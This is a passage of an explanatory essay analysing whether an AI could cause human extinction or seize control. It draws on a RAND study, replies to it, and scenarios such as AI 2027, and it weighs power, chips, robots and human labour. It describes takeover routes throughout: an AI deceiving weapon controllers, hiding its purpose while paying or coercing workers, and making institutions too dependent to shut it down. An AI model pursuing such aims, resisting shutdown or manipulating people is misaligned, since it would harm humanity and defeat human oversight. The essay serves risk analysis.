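| Nuclear war | Control of the weapons, or the ability to deceive the people who control them | No plausible way to cause extinction |
| Engineered pathogens | The means to make and spread them, and then to reach isolated survivors | Possible; the team could not say how likely |
| Extreme global warming | Secret production of potent greenhouse gases on an industrial scale | A true extinction threat, but AI's role is unclear |

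Human extinction would be very hard to cause. The world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads couldn't directly hit everyone, because people are too numerous and spread out. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors would be enough for humanity to recover.

The team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed by any of these routes. It would have to aim at extinction, gain control of the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep operating after the people who maintained it were gone. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

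RAND's result has little bearing on a takeover that leaves people alive. In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from June 2025, the Existential Risk Observatory argues that conquerors rarely kill everyone, only enough people to make resistance look pointless. Its example is the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed, by the reply's count, 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the country's population.

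The general point is right, but the example also shows how much physical force a conqueror needs. German troops had already invaded the Netherlands and were fighting in Rotterdam, and Germany threatened to bomb other cities. It then kept soldiers and police in the country for five years. An AI that could destroy a city but had nobody on the ground would be in a much weaker position.

The Observatory also criticises RAND for studying only three routes, since a superintelligent AI might think of others. That is possible, but it makes the claim almost impossible to test. The Observatory itself acknowledges that calculations can do little to prove or disprove such scenarios.

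### What an AI needs to keep running

RAND's fourth requirement is the main difference between extinction and takeover. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study's warning that, once enough people had died, the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down". An AI that wanted to outlive humanity would therefore need robots to do everything its maintainers do now, whereas one that wanted to rule over people could keep those maintainers at work.

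An AI seeking lasting control would need a lot of physical infrastructure. A large AI site draws tens to hundreds of megawatts and needs cooling, water and fast optical cables, as *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) describes. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) adds that one company dominates the supply of the best AI chips and another dominates their manufacture, using equipment from other firms. The paper also notes that this dependence would shrink if capable AI needed much less computing.

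The most urgent of these needs is electricity. A data centre that loses power stops as soon as any backup supply runs out, so an AI would depend most immediately on the people who supply fuel and keep the grid working. Chips are a less urgent need because they wear out slowly. In 2024 Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during a 54-day training run on 16,384 chips, about half of them caused by faulty chips or their memory. Even if each of those faults had destroyed a chip, only about 9% of the chips would have failed in a year at that rate. An AI that lost access to every chip factory might therefore keep running for years, though it could not grow.

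Robots could eventually take over all this work. Forethought sees the main obstacles to general-purpose robots as teaching them to move as flexibly as people do and making them cheaply. People would have to help build the first ones, although AI could design them and manage the workers. After that, robots could mine materials and build more robots, factories and power stations.

An AI might also try to escape human control by moving its industry into space. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) argues that this would reduce the AI's dependence on people in stages, because early bases would still need precision parts and tools from Earth. The paper estimates that the whole process would take several decades to a century, which is far too slow for an early takeover.

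### Whether people would do the work

Some people conclude from this that an AI could not take over until robots had replaced human workers, because until then power-station staff could walk out and technicians could unplug its computers. On this view, if robots took decades to build and spread, society would get many of AI's benefits before a takeover was possible.

Others reply that the AI could pay, persuade or threaten people to do the work in the meantime. In *AI 2027*, the workers in the special zones have lost other jobs to AI and are drawn by high salaries and shares in the business. An engineer can keep a power station running without having a view on who governs. Many such people would have to realise what was happening and act together to switch off a hostile AI, and each would risk losing their job or worse.

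Mass strikes have helped defeat some attempts to rule by force but have failed to stop others. In March 1920, rebel soldiers seized Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. A general strike cut off much of the city's water, gas and electricity, many civil servants refused to cooperate, and the coup collapsed within days. In February 1941, workers in Amsterdam and nearby towns went on strike against the German occupiers' persecution of Jews. The occupiers crushed the strike in about two days and ruled for another four years.

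One important difference was how much force the rulers could use. An AI without robots would have to get that force from people, so it would need loyal soldiers and police as well as engineers. It could hire some of them with money, but they would know much more about what they were doing than the staff of a power station. Persuasion experiments don't measure how many would agree, since participants gave up at most a small bonus. Coercion could therefore reduce the number of people whose willing support an AI needed, but the AI would still depend on people.

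Paying workers could also be enough for a gradual takeover, as long as most people didn't recognise it as one. The AI would then have a reason to treat people well, at least for a time. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models this mathematically. People have bargaining power while the AI needs them or would suffer from a conflict with them. Once it no longer needs them, it gains nothing from trading with them, and they may end up with less than they had before AI if it also wants their land, energy and materials. The result applies to an AI that doesn't care about people, and the paper acknowledges that any laws that still bound the AI would protect them. If this is right, dependence on human labour would delay a complete takeover but not prevent it.

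People may also come to depend on the AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that disabling a system that runs banks, hospitals and transport could do great damage, so its owners might hesitate even if they had the legal right and the physical means. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares such an AI to a power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense harm. Backup systems, staff who can still do the work by hand and rehearsals of the changeover would reduce that harm.

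This kind of dependence, like the access that organisations give an AI, grows only as AI spreads, so a takeover that relied on it would probably not come long before the benefits. It could come well before them if a few powerful institutions came to rely on an AI first. In *AI 2027*, within a few months senior officials feel unable to work without Agent-5, while the public still has no access to it.

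A small group of people using an obedient AI would have some advantages over an AI acting alone. Its members might already command soldiers or run a company, with people used to obeying their orders. In the other ending of *AI 2027*, a committee of officials and company leaders gains this kind of power over everyone else, though it uses it fairly well. One risk, according to the scenario's summary, is that such rulers could later rely on loyal AIs instead of their former allies. But until robots could do the physical work, the rulers would need people to run the power stations and make the chips.
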